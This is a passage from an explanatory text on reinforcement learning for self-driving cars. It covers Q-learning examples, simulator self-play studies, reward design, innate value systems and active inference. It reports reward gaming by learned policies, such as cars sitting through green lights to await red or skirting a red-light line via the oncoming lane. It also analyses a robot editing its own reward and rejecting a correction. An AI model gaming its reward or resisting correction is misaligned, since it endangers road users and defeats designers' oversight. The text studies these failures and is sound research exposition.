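Suppose a car is behind a slow truck on a two-lane road. Following the truck is worth 1. Pulling out pays 0 at once and puts the car alongside the truck, where its only option is to carry on. Carrying on pays 3 if the overtake succeeds and −20 if it ends in a crash, and the trip ends either way. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and both overtaking estimates start at 0. The car makes two successful attempts and then crashes:

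| Attempt | Result | Value of pulling out | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Success | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 3 | Crash | 1.35 | −8.875 |
| 4 | Not yet known | −3.32 | −8.875 |

On the first attempt, pulling out earns nothing and leads to a state whose value is still 0, so the value of pulling out stays at 0. Carrying on then earns 3, and the value of carrying on moves halfway from 0 to 3, to 1.5. On the second attempt, pulling out leads to a state now worth 1.5, so the value of pulling out rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675. Carrying on earns 3 again, and its value rises to 2.25. On the third attempt, the car updates the value of pulling out before it crashes, so that value rises again, to 0.675 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2.25 − 0.675) = 1.35.

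The crash lowers only the value of carrying on. Pulling out is still worth 1.35 to the car, which is more than the 1 for following, so a car that always picks the higher value would pull out again straight after the crash. Its estimate falls only when it does so:

1.35 + 0.5 × (0.9 × (−8.875) − 1.35) ≈ −3.32

Many systems avoid this delay by storing past steps and repeating the update on them, which is called experience replay. If the car replayed its third pull-out after the crash, its value estimate would reach −3.32 without the car leaving its lane.

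The max term would matter if the car could also brake and drop back behind the truck. Suppose the learned value of that option were 0.5 by the fourth attempt, with everything else the same. The update would then use 0.5 instead of −8.875, and the value of pulling out would fall only to 0.9, because the car could still drop back after pulling out.

A car that always picked the higher value would never have started overtaking, since its first two estimates were below 1. It has to explore by sometimes trying an action that looks worse. After the fourth attempt, it would also need to explore to find out whether the crash was bad luck. If the true risk is 5%, pulling out is worth 0.9 × 1.85 = 1.665, and the car is wrong to give up. A lower learning rate makes single events matter less. At 0.05, the crash would have lowered the value of carrying on by about 1 point instead of 11, but the car would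 also have learned more slowly from its successes.

The car learned about the danger only by crashing. A near miss gives the same reward of 3 as a safe overtake, so the first two attempts would have taught the car the same thing whether it had a kilometre of clear road or missed an oncoming van by a metre. Rare dangers are even harder to learn about. If one overtake in 10,000 ends in a crash, a car has a 37% chance of completing its first 10,000 overtakes without crashing.

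Even a car that had learned everything perfectly would take large risks under this reward. Pulling out beats following whenever

0.9 × [3(1 − p) − 20p] > 1

where p is the chance of a crash. That is true for any p below about 8.2%, so the car should overtake even if one attempt in 13 ends in a crash. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the designers would have to change the −20 to about −18,900. As with the duck chase, more driving could never show the car that −20 was too mild.

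### Learning a model instead

A model-based learner also gathers experience, but uses it to estimate the environment's dynamics and the reward, then derives a policy from those estimates. According to *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), model-based methods tend to need less data, but their results can be only as good as the model they learn, whereas model-free learning can in theory handle any task.

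After three attempts, a model-based car has counted two successes and one crash, so it estimates the risk of a crash at one in three. It values pulling out at 0.9 × (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 20) = −4.2 and stays behind the truck. The Q-learning car pulls out again after the same experience. Experience replay removes much of this difference, though neither car's estimate is reliable after three attempts.

The difference is larger when the goal changes. Suppose both cars have overtaken thousands of times, the true crash risk is 1%, and both assign pulling out a value of about 2.5. The designers then change the crash penalty from 20 to 20,000. The model-based car keeps its risk estimate of 1%, calculates a new value of about −177, and stops overtaking before its next trip. The model-free car has stored only the 2.5, from which it can't separate the old penalty and the risk. It keeps overtaking until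 it crashes under the new penalty, on average after about 100 attempts. Its designers could correct the value sooner by replaying old trips with the new penalty, if someone has saved those trips.

A model may help less when the dynamics change. Suppose heavy rain raises the crash risk of overtaking from 1% to 15%. A model-based car that only counts outcomes, with 10 crashes in 1,000 dry attempts and 3 in 20 wet ones, would estimate the risk at 1.3% and continue to overtake. A Q-learning car with a high learning rate might react sooner. Models help most when the car can find out about a change directly. If a bridge closes, a planner can delete it from the map and calculate a new route, while a model-free car that can't observe the closure may have to drive to the bridge several times before its updates lower the values of the earlier junctions.

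### A real car on a private road

Kendall and colleagues' main contribution was an experiment with a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, on 250 m of private road. Others had already used reinforcement learning to make a real car follow a GPS route, but this was the first demonstration with a deep neural network. The model-free algorithm used images from one forward-facing camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, to set a new steering angle and a target speed. It trained one network to estimate Q by reducing the temporal-difference error, and another to choose actions with high Q estimates.

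The reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. A state's value was thus roughly the average distance the car would cover from there before somebody had to intervene. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed needed 11 interventions on the 250 m road. The learned policy needed one after 35 attempts and 37 minutes of training. A second version, which first compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers, drove the whole road without help after 11 attempts, 15 minutes and 195.5 m of practice.

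Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each version, on one short road at low speed, so the experiment shows only that learning of this kind can work on a real car. People also influenced the learning in ways other than choosing the reward. The researchers first tuned the algorithm in a simulator. The safety driver decided when the car was beyond recovery, so a more nervous driver would have given the car a different value signal. The driver also put the car back in its lane and could delete an attempt that had ended for some other reason, such as another driver wanting to use the road.

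The researchers noted two problems with their reward. A car could increase its distance by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. Interventions also become rarer as the car improves, so it has less to learn from.

Two years later, *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020) tested both model-free and model-based methods on a miniature car with a camera. Existing algorithms learned to drive the test tracks in under five minutes of practice. Such experiments are practical largely because the car can leave the track without doing harm.

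### Practice in simulators

A full-sized car in traffic can't learn by crashing thousands of times, so most of this research takes place in simulators. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a fast simulator called Gigaflow. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) looked for a simpler reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) adapted Gigaflow's approach to a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the result.

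All three train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy directly instead of looking up the highest Q. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a learned value function had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. Like Q-learning, it doesn't use the environment dynamics. But people supplied a great deal else:

| | Reward and penalties | What the car observes | Where it practises |
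|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Reaching goals and keeping straight and central in the lane; penalties for collisions, red lights, stop signs and harsh movements | Size, position and velocity of nearby road users; lanes, road edges, stop lines and lights; distance to the goal | Variations on eight synthetic maps, with up to 150 road users |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Share of the route completed, reduced by five kinds of minor violation | A simplified view from above, its own speed and controls, and the speed limit | Simulated towns with rule-driven traffic and staged hazards |
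| Sisask and colleagues | Reaching waypoints, moving, and keeping straight and central in the lane; penalties for collisions, road edges, red lights and harsh movements | Up to 63 nearby objects, without labels, and 200 pieces of road | 436 km of lanes in Tartu, with 32 vehicles in each small area |

None of these cars has to find a pedestrian in a camera image, because the simulator supplies the positions. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors could supply this information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) does train its cars on simulated images, but without reinforcement learning.

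### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

In Gigaflow, one policy controls every moving road user, an arrangement known as self-play. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, and *TerraZero* (2026) points out that this produces harder situations without anyone designing them. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The run costs under $8,000 at the researchers' figure of less than $5 per million km.

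The policy needed much of that distance. In one test, several highway lanes merged into one around an obstruction. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed, and they merged reliably only after about 90 million km. By the end, the value function already predicted the results of most ordinary driving, so the system skipped up to 80% of its experience to concentrate on the steps where the prediction was wrong.

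The finished policy beat the previous best systems on three standard tests, including two built from recordings of real traffic, although it had never trained on human driving. In one of the tests, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a separate long simulation, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. This isn't comparable to the American average of one police-reported crash about every 829,000 km, because the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to put safety first, and all the other drivers were copies of the same policy.

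Gigaflow also partly addresses the problem of changing goals. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for the parts of the reward, and the policy receives these weights as an input, so it learns to drive for many different rewards. Lowering the weight on red lights later makes the car more likely to run them, with no further training. But this works only for outcomes included in the original reward, which has no weight for frightening a pedestrian.

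### A reward with one main term

CaRL's car earns reward only for completing its route:

reward = percentage of route completed in this step × soft penalties − T

Each soft penalty multiplies the points for progress by a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the car completes 0.5% of its route in one step, driving 4 km/h over the speed limit (a factor of 0.5) and exceeding one of six comfort limits (a factor of about 0.92). It earns 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.23 points. The other soft penalties are for leaving the proper lanes, straying from the lane centre and coming within about a second of a collision. The trip ends if the car hits something, leaves the road, runs a red light, fails to stop at a stop sign, strays more than 30 m from the route or stands still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights.

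Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the reward from an earlier system, Roach, which rewarded the car for matching a target speed. At a red light the target was zero, so the car earned points by standing still, and some cars learned to sit through a green light and wait for the next red. When the car learned from small batches of experience, its driving score was 34 out of 100 with Roach's reward and 21 with the simpler one. With batches four times as large, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2, while the score with the simpler reward rose to 38. After 300 million training steps, CaRL reached 64. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it was given the type of each simulated hazard in advance.

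CaRL also beat Think2Drive, a model-based system that scored only 7. This is weak evidence about which kind of learning works better, because Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild Think2Drive from an incomplete description and trained it for about 2 million steps, less than 1% of CaRL's training.

CaRL's reward fails the parked-car check from Knox and colleagues. A car that completes half its route perfectly and then crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49 points before discounting, while a parked car earns 0. By this measure, driving beats staying parked at any crash rate. The designers kept the crash penalty T small so that a beginner wouldn't learn to stay parked. A car that crashes halfway also loses the chance to earn the other 50 points, so the reward still favors finishing the route safely when the car can. But the reward can't show whether the car drives well enough to be on the road at all.

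Even this reward depends on many small choices. Without the lane-centre penalty, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lanes. In another simulator, each scene lasts 15 seconds whether or not the car has finished. There, the car drove aggressively to collect its points early, so the team had to add a bonus for surviving.

### What happened in Tartu where a reward was missing

The Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of simulated routes, while Gigaflow's scored 93. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had not been trained on the simulator's maps. The better of the two Tartu policies collided about as rarely as Gigaflow's, so most of the lost points came from other mistakes. Sisask and colleagues traced several of these to the reward.

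The simulator marks a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car loses points for crossing that line. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car drove around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

The reward included no penalty for ignoring stop signs or yield signs. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that had to give way. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the cars, behaviour changed in only one case. The reward covered collisions but not right of way, so the cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who should go first. The researchers have no general way to compute whether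 a car has yielded properly, so they can't simply add a term for it to the reward.

The result was similar at crosswalks, where the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it passed in front.

### Dynamics that somebody else wrote

"Model-free" describes the learner's algorithm. When Q-learning runs in a simulator, other people have already written the probabilities it leaves out into the simulator's code. If the overtaking car trains there, it learns how often overtaking ends in a crash in the simulator rather than on the road.

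Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that rare bugs eventually caused most of the remaining collisions and off-road incidents. Many of the off-road incidents happened at gaps between pieces of the map, some less than a millimetre wide, that don't exist on real roads. The team had to watch recordings to separate the policy's mistakes from the simulator's. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians use the same equations of motion as its vehicles, so they move like small bicycles and can't step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and goals.

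Such details proved important when the Tartu team moved its policies to CARLA, an open-source simulator with more complex vehicle physics. The cars steered too much or too little and made no real progress until the team varied each training car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way, without including the amount in the policy's input.

The team also varied the grip of the tyres, because early cars had taken sharp bends at impossible speeds. Even the lowest grip allowed braking of about 6.9 m/s², and the policy could brake at no more than about 4.4 m/s², so in training the tyres always had enough grip for full braking in a straight line. On the slippery road in the RSS example, the car could brake at only 2 m/s². Estonia has icy winters, and nothing in training would have taught these cars to leave a longer gap on ice.

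Other drivers are part of the environment dynamics too. In self-play, the oncoming driver runs the same policy and may help an overtaking car out of trouble. Suppose the crash risk is therefore 1% in the simulator but 15% on a real road. The car learns that pulling out is worth about 2.5, but on the real road it is worth about −0.4, so the car should stay behind the truck. Something similar may have happened to the Tartu policies in CARLA, where other cars follow fixed rules. The policies sometimes pulled out to pass, met an oncoming car and stopped, and then neither car moved. Three of the better policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues think that it relied too much on other drivers' cooperation.

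Researchers disagree about how to make simulated traffic more realistic. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and uses a model of human driving to keep them closer to how people drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) has the cars practise on a simulated map of the new city, without any recordings from it. Self-play may not always justify the extra training. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one policy to drive a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic, and others to drive up to ten of the neighbouring cars as well. The self-play policies trained for twice as many updates but did no better on average.

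## What a robot's value system must be given in advance

In the driving experiments described so far, people wrote the reward, which was forward speed for the Twizy and route completion for CaRL. A robot's value system rates events as good or bad, and those ratings steer its learning. A robot can learn some of this system itself, but there is a simple argument that it can't learn all of it.

### The regress argument

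Suppose a car hangs back near wheelchairs because its value function rates hanging back highly. It learned that value function from a reward that included −1,000 for hitting someone. It may have learned the −1,000 too, by trying to match people's ratings of recorded trips. But then something made matching those ratings count as success, and if the car also learned that, we can ask what it learned it from.

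In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that pleasure and pain aren't features of the physical world, so an animal that learns from them must have a mechanism that evaluates what happens to it. If learning changes that mechanism, a second mechanism has to evaluate the changes. To avoid an infinite regress, they write, "at least one such system cannot be learned".

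One possible way out is a loop in which two evaluators train each other. Suppose one rates tailgating at +4 and the other at −2, and each moves towards the other at the same rate. They settle on +1. If the second had started at −6, they would have settled on −1. The loop avoids the infinite chain, but the final rating still depends on starting ratings and an adjustment rule that the car did not learn.

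Even a robot that learns without rewards relies on a standard that people built in. A car can learn to predict its next camera image without receiving any reward, but its algorithm still changes the predictions to make them more accurate, so its built-in standard is accuracy. That is a poor standard for driving, since a car can predict a collision perfectly without avoiding it.

A third approach is to let a teacher supply the evaluation while the robot operates, for example by pressing a button. This works, and much of the standard can then be supplied after the robot starts operating. The robot still needs a built-in instruction to treat the button as a value signal.

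The argument holds, but it shows only that some standard has to come from outside the robot's own learning. It doesn't show that the standard must be detailed, since the instruction about the button is enough to stop the regress. Nor does it show that the standard must be permanent, because a robot could drop it after learning another, or that it must be right, because a reward of +1,000 for hitting people would stop the regress just as well as −1,000.

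### How accurate an innate standard has to be

Batali and Grundy tested how good an evolved standard needs to be, using simulated creatures in tiny worlds. Each world has 16 states and four actions, and each state adds +1, 0 or −1 to a creature's fitness, which determines how well it reproduces. In one design, every creature inherits two neural networks. The first scores states and stays fixed for life. The second chooses actions, and the creature trains it on the first's scores.

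In the first generation, the inherited scores were essentially random and learning didn't improve the creatures' behaviour, but by generation 20 it did. By generation 200, in the world where learning helped most, the correlation between the inherited scores and true fitness was just over 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Giving the creatures five times as long to learn didn't raise the correlation further.

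Some of the remaining errors were useful. One creature's scoring network rated three neutral states about as highly as good ones. In one state of this world, none of the four possible actions leads to a good state, and two lead to bad ones. Because the creature overrated a neutral state it could reach from there, it learned to go to that state and avoided both bad ones. Batali and Grundy found such distortions in every simulation they ran, and saw no benefit to accurate representations in these worlds.

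This is good evidence that an innate standard can be wrong in places and still guide learning well, but much weaker evidence that a car's designers can tolerate errors. The errors that survived in these simulations did little harm or some good, because creatures with worse errors left fewer descendants. No similar process removes a designer's mistakes from a reward function unless somebody tests the resulting behaviour against a better standard. Correlation is also a poor way to detect rare errors. If a car's score were right about 999 situations in 1,000 and wrong only about people in wheelchairs, the correlation would hardly change.

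Learning helped much less in the other two worlds. In one of them, the correlation levelled off near 0.25. Batali and Grundy argue that learning helps when it splits a hard problem into two easier ones, with evolution finding which states are good and the creature learning how to reach them. In those two worlds, each part was hard by itself.

### Pain, hunger and curiosity

A designer who doesn't have time for hundreds of generations can build the value signals in directly. Merrick (2010) reviews several kinds in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*. Some robots have neuromodulatory systems, which imitate how certain brain signals change the way other neurons respond. Researchers have used these systems to make robots adapt what they approach and avoid. Other robots have drives, which push them to restore some quantity, such as battery charge,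 to a healthy level.

In a car, a jolt to the bumper could serve as pain and a low battery as hunger. The car might then learn to recharge on time and stay away from walls. But these signals measure only harm to the car. A deep pothole may jolt it more than a slow collision with a pedestrian would, and frightening someone doesn't jolt it at all. To make the car careful with people, the designers would have to add a signal for harm to people, which no simple sensor measures.

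Animals also do things that meet no immediate bodily need. Singh and colleagues recount that monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, and will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Robot designers have tried to reproduce this behavior by giving robots curiosity, which makes some feature of a robot's own experience rewarding.

Merrick compared four value systems for robots. The first is based on novelty and rewards the robot for encountering things it hasn't encountered lately. This reward fades with repetition and recovers when the robot stays away. The second is based on interest, and its reward is highest for things that are moderately new. The third is based on competence and rewards situations the robot is still getting better at predicting. In the fourth, a baseline, rewards are random.

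The test robot was a Lego "crab" with one motor for its left legs and one for its right. It could sense the motors' movement and position and its own tilt and acceleration. Each value system ran five times, for 4,000 steps or about half an hour, and the robot learned from the rewards through Q-learning. Merrick measured how much of the time the robot spent repeating a cycle of postures, because walking is such a cycle.

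All three forms of curiosity produced significantly more stable behaviour than random rewards, with no significant difference between the three. With random rewards, the most common cycle was a single action, which generally meant holding a posture. It was two actions long with interest and competence, and three with novelty. But the robots still spent more than half their time outside any learned cycle. The cycles were mostly simple, such as raising and lowering a leg, and none of the robots learned to walk.

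In earlier work, a simpler robot with one motor for all its legs had learned to walk. Its version of competence also penalised it for keeping the same posture, which gave it a little extra guidance about what the designers wanted. The simpler body probably helped as well.

Small design choices could also stop a robot from doing anything, even when its drive was meant to make it explore. Merrick's interest function gave a negative reward for very familiar things. Without this negative reward, the reward for the starting posture shrank to a tiny positive number but stayed above the zeros for postures the robot had never tried, so the robot never left its starting posture.

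Curiosity alone wouldn't make a car drive acceptably, because none of these rewards depends on whether anyone gets hurt. A novelty-seeking car would get a large reward from its first collision. The reward would fade after several more, but only because collisions had become familiar. A competence-seeking car might practise skidding for as long as it kept improving.

### Searching for a reward function

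Curiosity is more useful when it serves another aim, and designers can search for the right mixture of the two. In the early 1990s, Ackley and Littman simulated a population of creatures that each inherited two networks. One network chose actions, and the other evaluated the results and trained the first. Evolution tuned both. Batali and Grundy, who later adopted this arrangement, point out that the evaluating network started with an advantage because its inputs included the creature's health and energy, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced.

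Singh and colleagues ran two such searches. Their framework separates the fitness that designers care about from the reward an agent learns from. They took an evolutionary perspective, but their search didn't imitate evolution. In the first experiment, they tried 54,000 reward functions and kept the best.

In that experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes. Food is available only at the moment a closed box opens, and fitness is the amount the agent eats. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave the agent between 0.3 and 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was opening and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. A hungry agent was therefore penalized slightly less for opening a box than for doing anything else. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it had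 already learned to go to the boxes when food appeared.

The balance mattered. Some other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but it then didn't take the time to eat.

The second experiment shows more clearly why a good reward can differ from the goal. The agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and can't see it until they are in the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model bases its predictions only on what the agent can currently observe, so it keeps predicting a worm in places where the agent has already eaten one.

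Singh and colleagues compared three rewards over lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| A little for eating, much more for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The reward that exactly matched the designers' goal did worst by far. With it, the agent went back to where its model predicted a worm, found nothing and got stuck. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on trying actions the agent hadn't taken recently from its current square, and only 0.147 on eating.

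Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy under the eating reward, given the agent's faulty model, was to stay stuck. The exploration reward had to change the agent's goal, and keep doing so for its whole life. In the first experiment, too, the extra reward made up for a limit of the learner, in that case a short life. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with enough time, an unchanging world and an adequate view of it could do as well as possible with a reward for eating alone.

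The regress argument leaves open how much detail a reward needs. That depends partly on how limited the learner is. A weak learner may need rewards for exploring, opening boxes and other intermediate steps, while a stronger one can learn from a reward for the outcome alone.

For a car, the search would need a fitness function, such as safe arrivals minus some penalty for harm. Somebody has to choose that penalty, just as somebody chose the −1,000. The search can find better ways to teach the designers' goal, but it can't correct the goal. It also has to score each candidate over the whole lifetime of an agent that learns from it, so it would have to run in a simulator.

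### Robots that change their own rewards

The rewards in some of these experiments changed while the agent was operating. Merrick's robot earned less novelty reward for lifting a leg the tenth time than the first, and the worm-seeking agent's reward for moving down a corridor depended on how recently it had last done so. In both cases, the designers had written the formula that turned experience into reward, and that formula stayed fixed, so the changing rewards did not mean that the agents were revising their own values.

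A robot could go further and rewrite the formula. In the duck chase example, the car has a 1% chance of hitting the woman if it goes at once. Under its original reward, going has an expected return of −0.1 and waiting has 6.2. Suppose the car considers cutting the penalty for hitting someone from 1,000 to 0. If it judges the change by the new reward, going is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the change looks excellent. If it judges by the old reward, the change would make it choose an action worth −0.1 over one worth 6.2, so it should refuse.

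Whether the car keeps its penalty therefore depends on which reward it uses to judge changes to its reward. If it had to learn that rule too, the regress would start again. The car should probably judge changes by its current reward, which prevents the penalty from being edited away but also prevents mistakes from being corrected. A car that starts with a penalty of 300, and so goes when it should wait, would reject a correction to 1,000 because waiting scores lower than going under its current reward.

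### A commanded goal and one bit

Most of the designs above need a reward function with several terms, but goal-conditioned learning needs only a very simple one. The robot receives a goal, such as a position on a map, as an input to its policy, and learns to reach whatever goal it is given.

A robot can learn to reach goals without a reward for getting closer, because every trip shows how to reach the place where it ended. If the robot sets out for the station and arrives at the park, the system relabels the trip as an example of how to reach the park and learns from it. In the contrastive version of this method, a network learns to distinguish places the robot reached after an action from places taken from other trips. The network's score then indicates how likely the action is to lead to a given goal, and the policy picks actions that score well for the goal it has received.

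None of this covers harm. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) add a single bit of information by ending an attempt at once if the robot fails, for example by falling over. They found that the existing method made poor use of that bit.

The existing method gives each trip's future the same total weight, however short that future was. For example, two trips might pass through the same goal, with one ending in a crash 10 steps after the action being scored and the other continuing for 500 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a future of L steps covers 1 − γᴸ of the total discounted weight, which is about 0.10 for the first trip and 0.99 for the second. The first trip should therefore get about a tenth of the second's weight, but the method scales both up to 1. Early in training, when most trips end in failure, the robot learns mainly from short trips that end badly.

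Li and colleagues' method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. It weights each trip by the share that survived, and it trains a small extra network to predict that share for any action. The policy then adds the logarithm of that prediction to the action's score.

They tested this on 12 simulated tasks, with attempts of up to 1,000 steps. These are three of them, with the older method's average first and Safe-CRL's second:

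| Task | Steps survived | Steps at the goal | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car among hazards | 465 → 550 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 74% → 80% |
| Four-legged robot on slippery ground | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Humanoid among large pits | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

The car's time at the goal is short because the goal moves as soon as the car reaches it. Survival and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. The share of attempts that reached the goal rose in seven tasks and fell in five, including the second task here. With the older method, the four-legged robot reached the goal slightly more often but tended to arrive too fast and fall over.

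The second correction, adding the survival term, produced most of the improvement. With the older method, a humanoid that had to walk to a goal without falling spent 14 steps at the goal. Reweighting the trips raised this to 28, adding only the survival term raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297.

A robot can learn a lot from a single bit. In one run, a simulated robot braked and took an S-shaped path between moving hazards, although nobody had rewarded braking or steering around obstacles. But a single bit is a seriously incomplete standard for driving.

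The researchers decided what counted as failure. In the car task, the hazards were ghosts that the car could drive straight through, but the researchers set the attempt to end when it entered one. Touching a wall in the maze tasks didn't count as failure. On a real road, somebody would have to make the same decision about kerbs, cyclists and floodwater. The method also doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure, so if scraping a bollard and killing someone both count as failures, they are treated as equally bad. Li and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly handle harms that leave the attempt running, which would usually include frightening a pedestrian or blocking an ambulance. The designers could end the attempt for those too, but the car would then treat frightening someone as just as bad as running her over.

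The method's discount factor, γ, also fixes how much risk the robot will accept to reach its goal sooner. The method maximises the discounted time spent at the goal before any failure, so a failure counts only as the loss of the time the robot would otherwise have spent there. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 100 steps by a safe road or in 50 by a dangerous short cut, and then stay there. With γ at 0.99, arriving 50 steps later multiplies the value by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the short cut scores higher as long as its chance of failure is below 39%. With γ at 0.9999, the limit falls to 0.5%, but a car that crashed once in 200 trips to save 50 steps each time would still be dangerous.

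Li and colleagues tried multiplying the survival term by 5. The robots generally survived longer, with mixed effects on reaching the goal. The researchers keep the multiplier at 1 because that value follows from their theory, and they don't want it adjusted to trade safety against speed. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a car on a public road would need a way to adjust that tradeoff and someone to set it. Even with Safe-CRL, the small car survived only 550 of its 1,000 steps on average.

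### Active inference

Active inference comes from neuroscience and uses no separate reward signal. The robot's probabilistic model of the world includes a distribution over the future states it prefers. In effect, the designers set a goal by giving good outcomes a high probability and bad outcomes a low one. The robot then looks for plans that it expects to make the world match this distribution.

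De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, presents the approach to engineers. The robot scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better. This has two parts. The first, called risk, measures how far the states the robot predicts under the plan differ from the states it prefers. The second, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew what state the world was in. For a plan u,

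G(u) = E[log q(x | u) − log p̂(x)] + E[H(y | x)]

Here x stands for future states and y for future observations. q is the robot's predictions, p̂ is its preferred distribution, H measures uncertainty, and E is the average over what the robot predicts.

The ambiguity term gives the robot a reason to look before it acts. In de Vries's example, a robot footballer whose view of the ball is blocked moves to see better before committing to an action. A car that couldn't see whether a police officer was directing traffic might creep forward for the same reason. Curiosity was the only reward for Merrick's robots, but here the drive for information and the preferred outcomes are parts of one score, so the robot can weigh them against each other.

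The preferences still need numbers. Return to the duck chase and suppose both plans give equally clear observations, so that only risk matters. (The example also leaves out two further terms, one for straying from what the model has learned to predict and one for habit.) Waiting leads to a late crossing for certain. Going at once leads to a prompt crossing 99% of the time and to hitting the woman 1% of the time. The designers give a prompt crossing a preferred probability of 0.6, a late one 0.4 and hitting someone one in a million, which sounds strict. With natural logarithms, the risk scores are

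waiting: log(1/0.4) = 0.92

going: 0.99 × log(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) = 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59

The car goes because it scores each outcome by the natural logarithm of its preferred probability, and the logarithm of a millionth is only about −14. To make the car wait, the designers would have to lower the preferred probability of hitting someone to about 5 × 10⁻²¹ or give promptness less weight.

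Matching a distribution also differs from maximizing a good outcome. Under these preferences, a plan that always produced a prompt crossing would have a risk of log(1/0.6) = 0.51. A plan that made the car late four times in ten would have a lower, and therefore better, risk of almost exactly 0. Designers who wrote 0.6 and 0.4 to express a mild preference for punctuality probably did not intend to favor the second plan.

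De Vries argues that active inference "avoids a separate reward-design layer". In reinforcement learning, he writes, a person has to design the reward, which is notoriously hard, and the robot has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether that reward is right. In active inference, the formula for scoring plans is the same for every task, and the preferences are part of the model, which can learn its parameters from experience.

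This is a real difference in how engineers would build the software. But it only moves the decision about what to prefer, because the 0.6, the 0.4 and the one in a million serve the same purpose as the 10 points, the −1 and the −1,000. De Vries largely concedes this later, when he says his discussion has assumed that the practitioner specifies the model, including its preferences.

The robot could learn the preferences instead, but then the regress argument applies to whatever guides that learning. De Vries describes an extra term that makes the robot seek observations that reduce its uncertainty about unknown parameters. His example is learning the environment dynamics, which would help the car correct its estimate of a 1% chance of hitting the woman if it goes at once. But learning the dynamics wouldn't determine how strongly the car should prefer to avoid hitting her. If the car took its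 preferences from the states it is usually in, and it had always driven in aggressive traffic, it might come to prefer small gaps.

There is also little evidence yet about how well such robots would perform. De Vries says that he presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods and that his contribution is the theoretical and architectural case. His main illustration, a team of robot footballers, is an untested sketch. He remarks that a team of human toddlers would probably beat the current champion humanoid robots, which is a fair reason to look for new methods but doesn't favour this one in particular.

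For a car, his point about doubt is probably the most useful part of the argument. A model that assigns probabilities to several possible preferences could represent uncertainty about what its designers wanted, which a single fixed reward can't. To reduce that uncertainty, the car would need evidence about what people want, such as their corrections or their answers to questions. Recordings of traffic would show how often drivers squeeze past cyclists, but the car would need a further assumption to work out whether they should.

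## Learning the goal from people

The simplest way for a car to learn a goal from traffic is to assume that drivers mostly do what they want. Their driving is then evidence of their goals, and the car can estimate a reward from it. People can also give evidence by choosing the better of two drives or by writing a reward. All three methods aim to teach the robot what ought to be rewarded, but people still have to supply the rule that turns the evidence into a reward, as the regress argument implies.

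### Watching people drive

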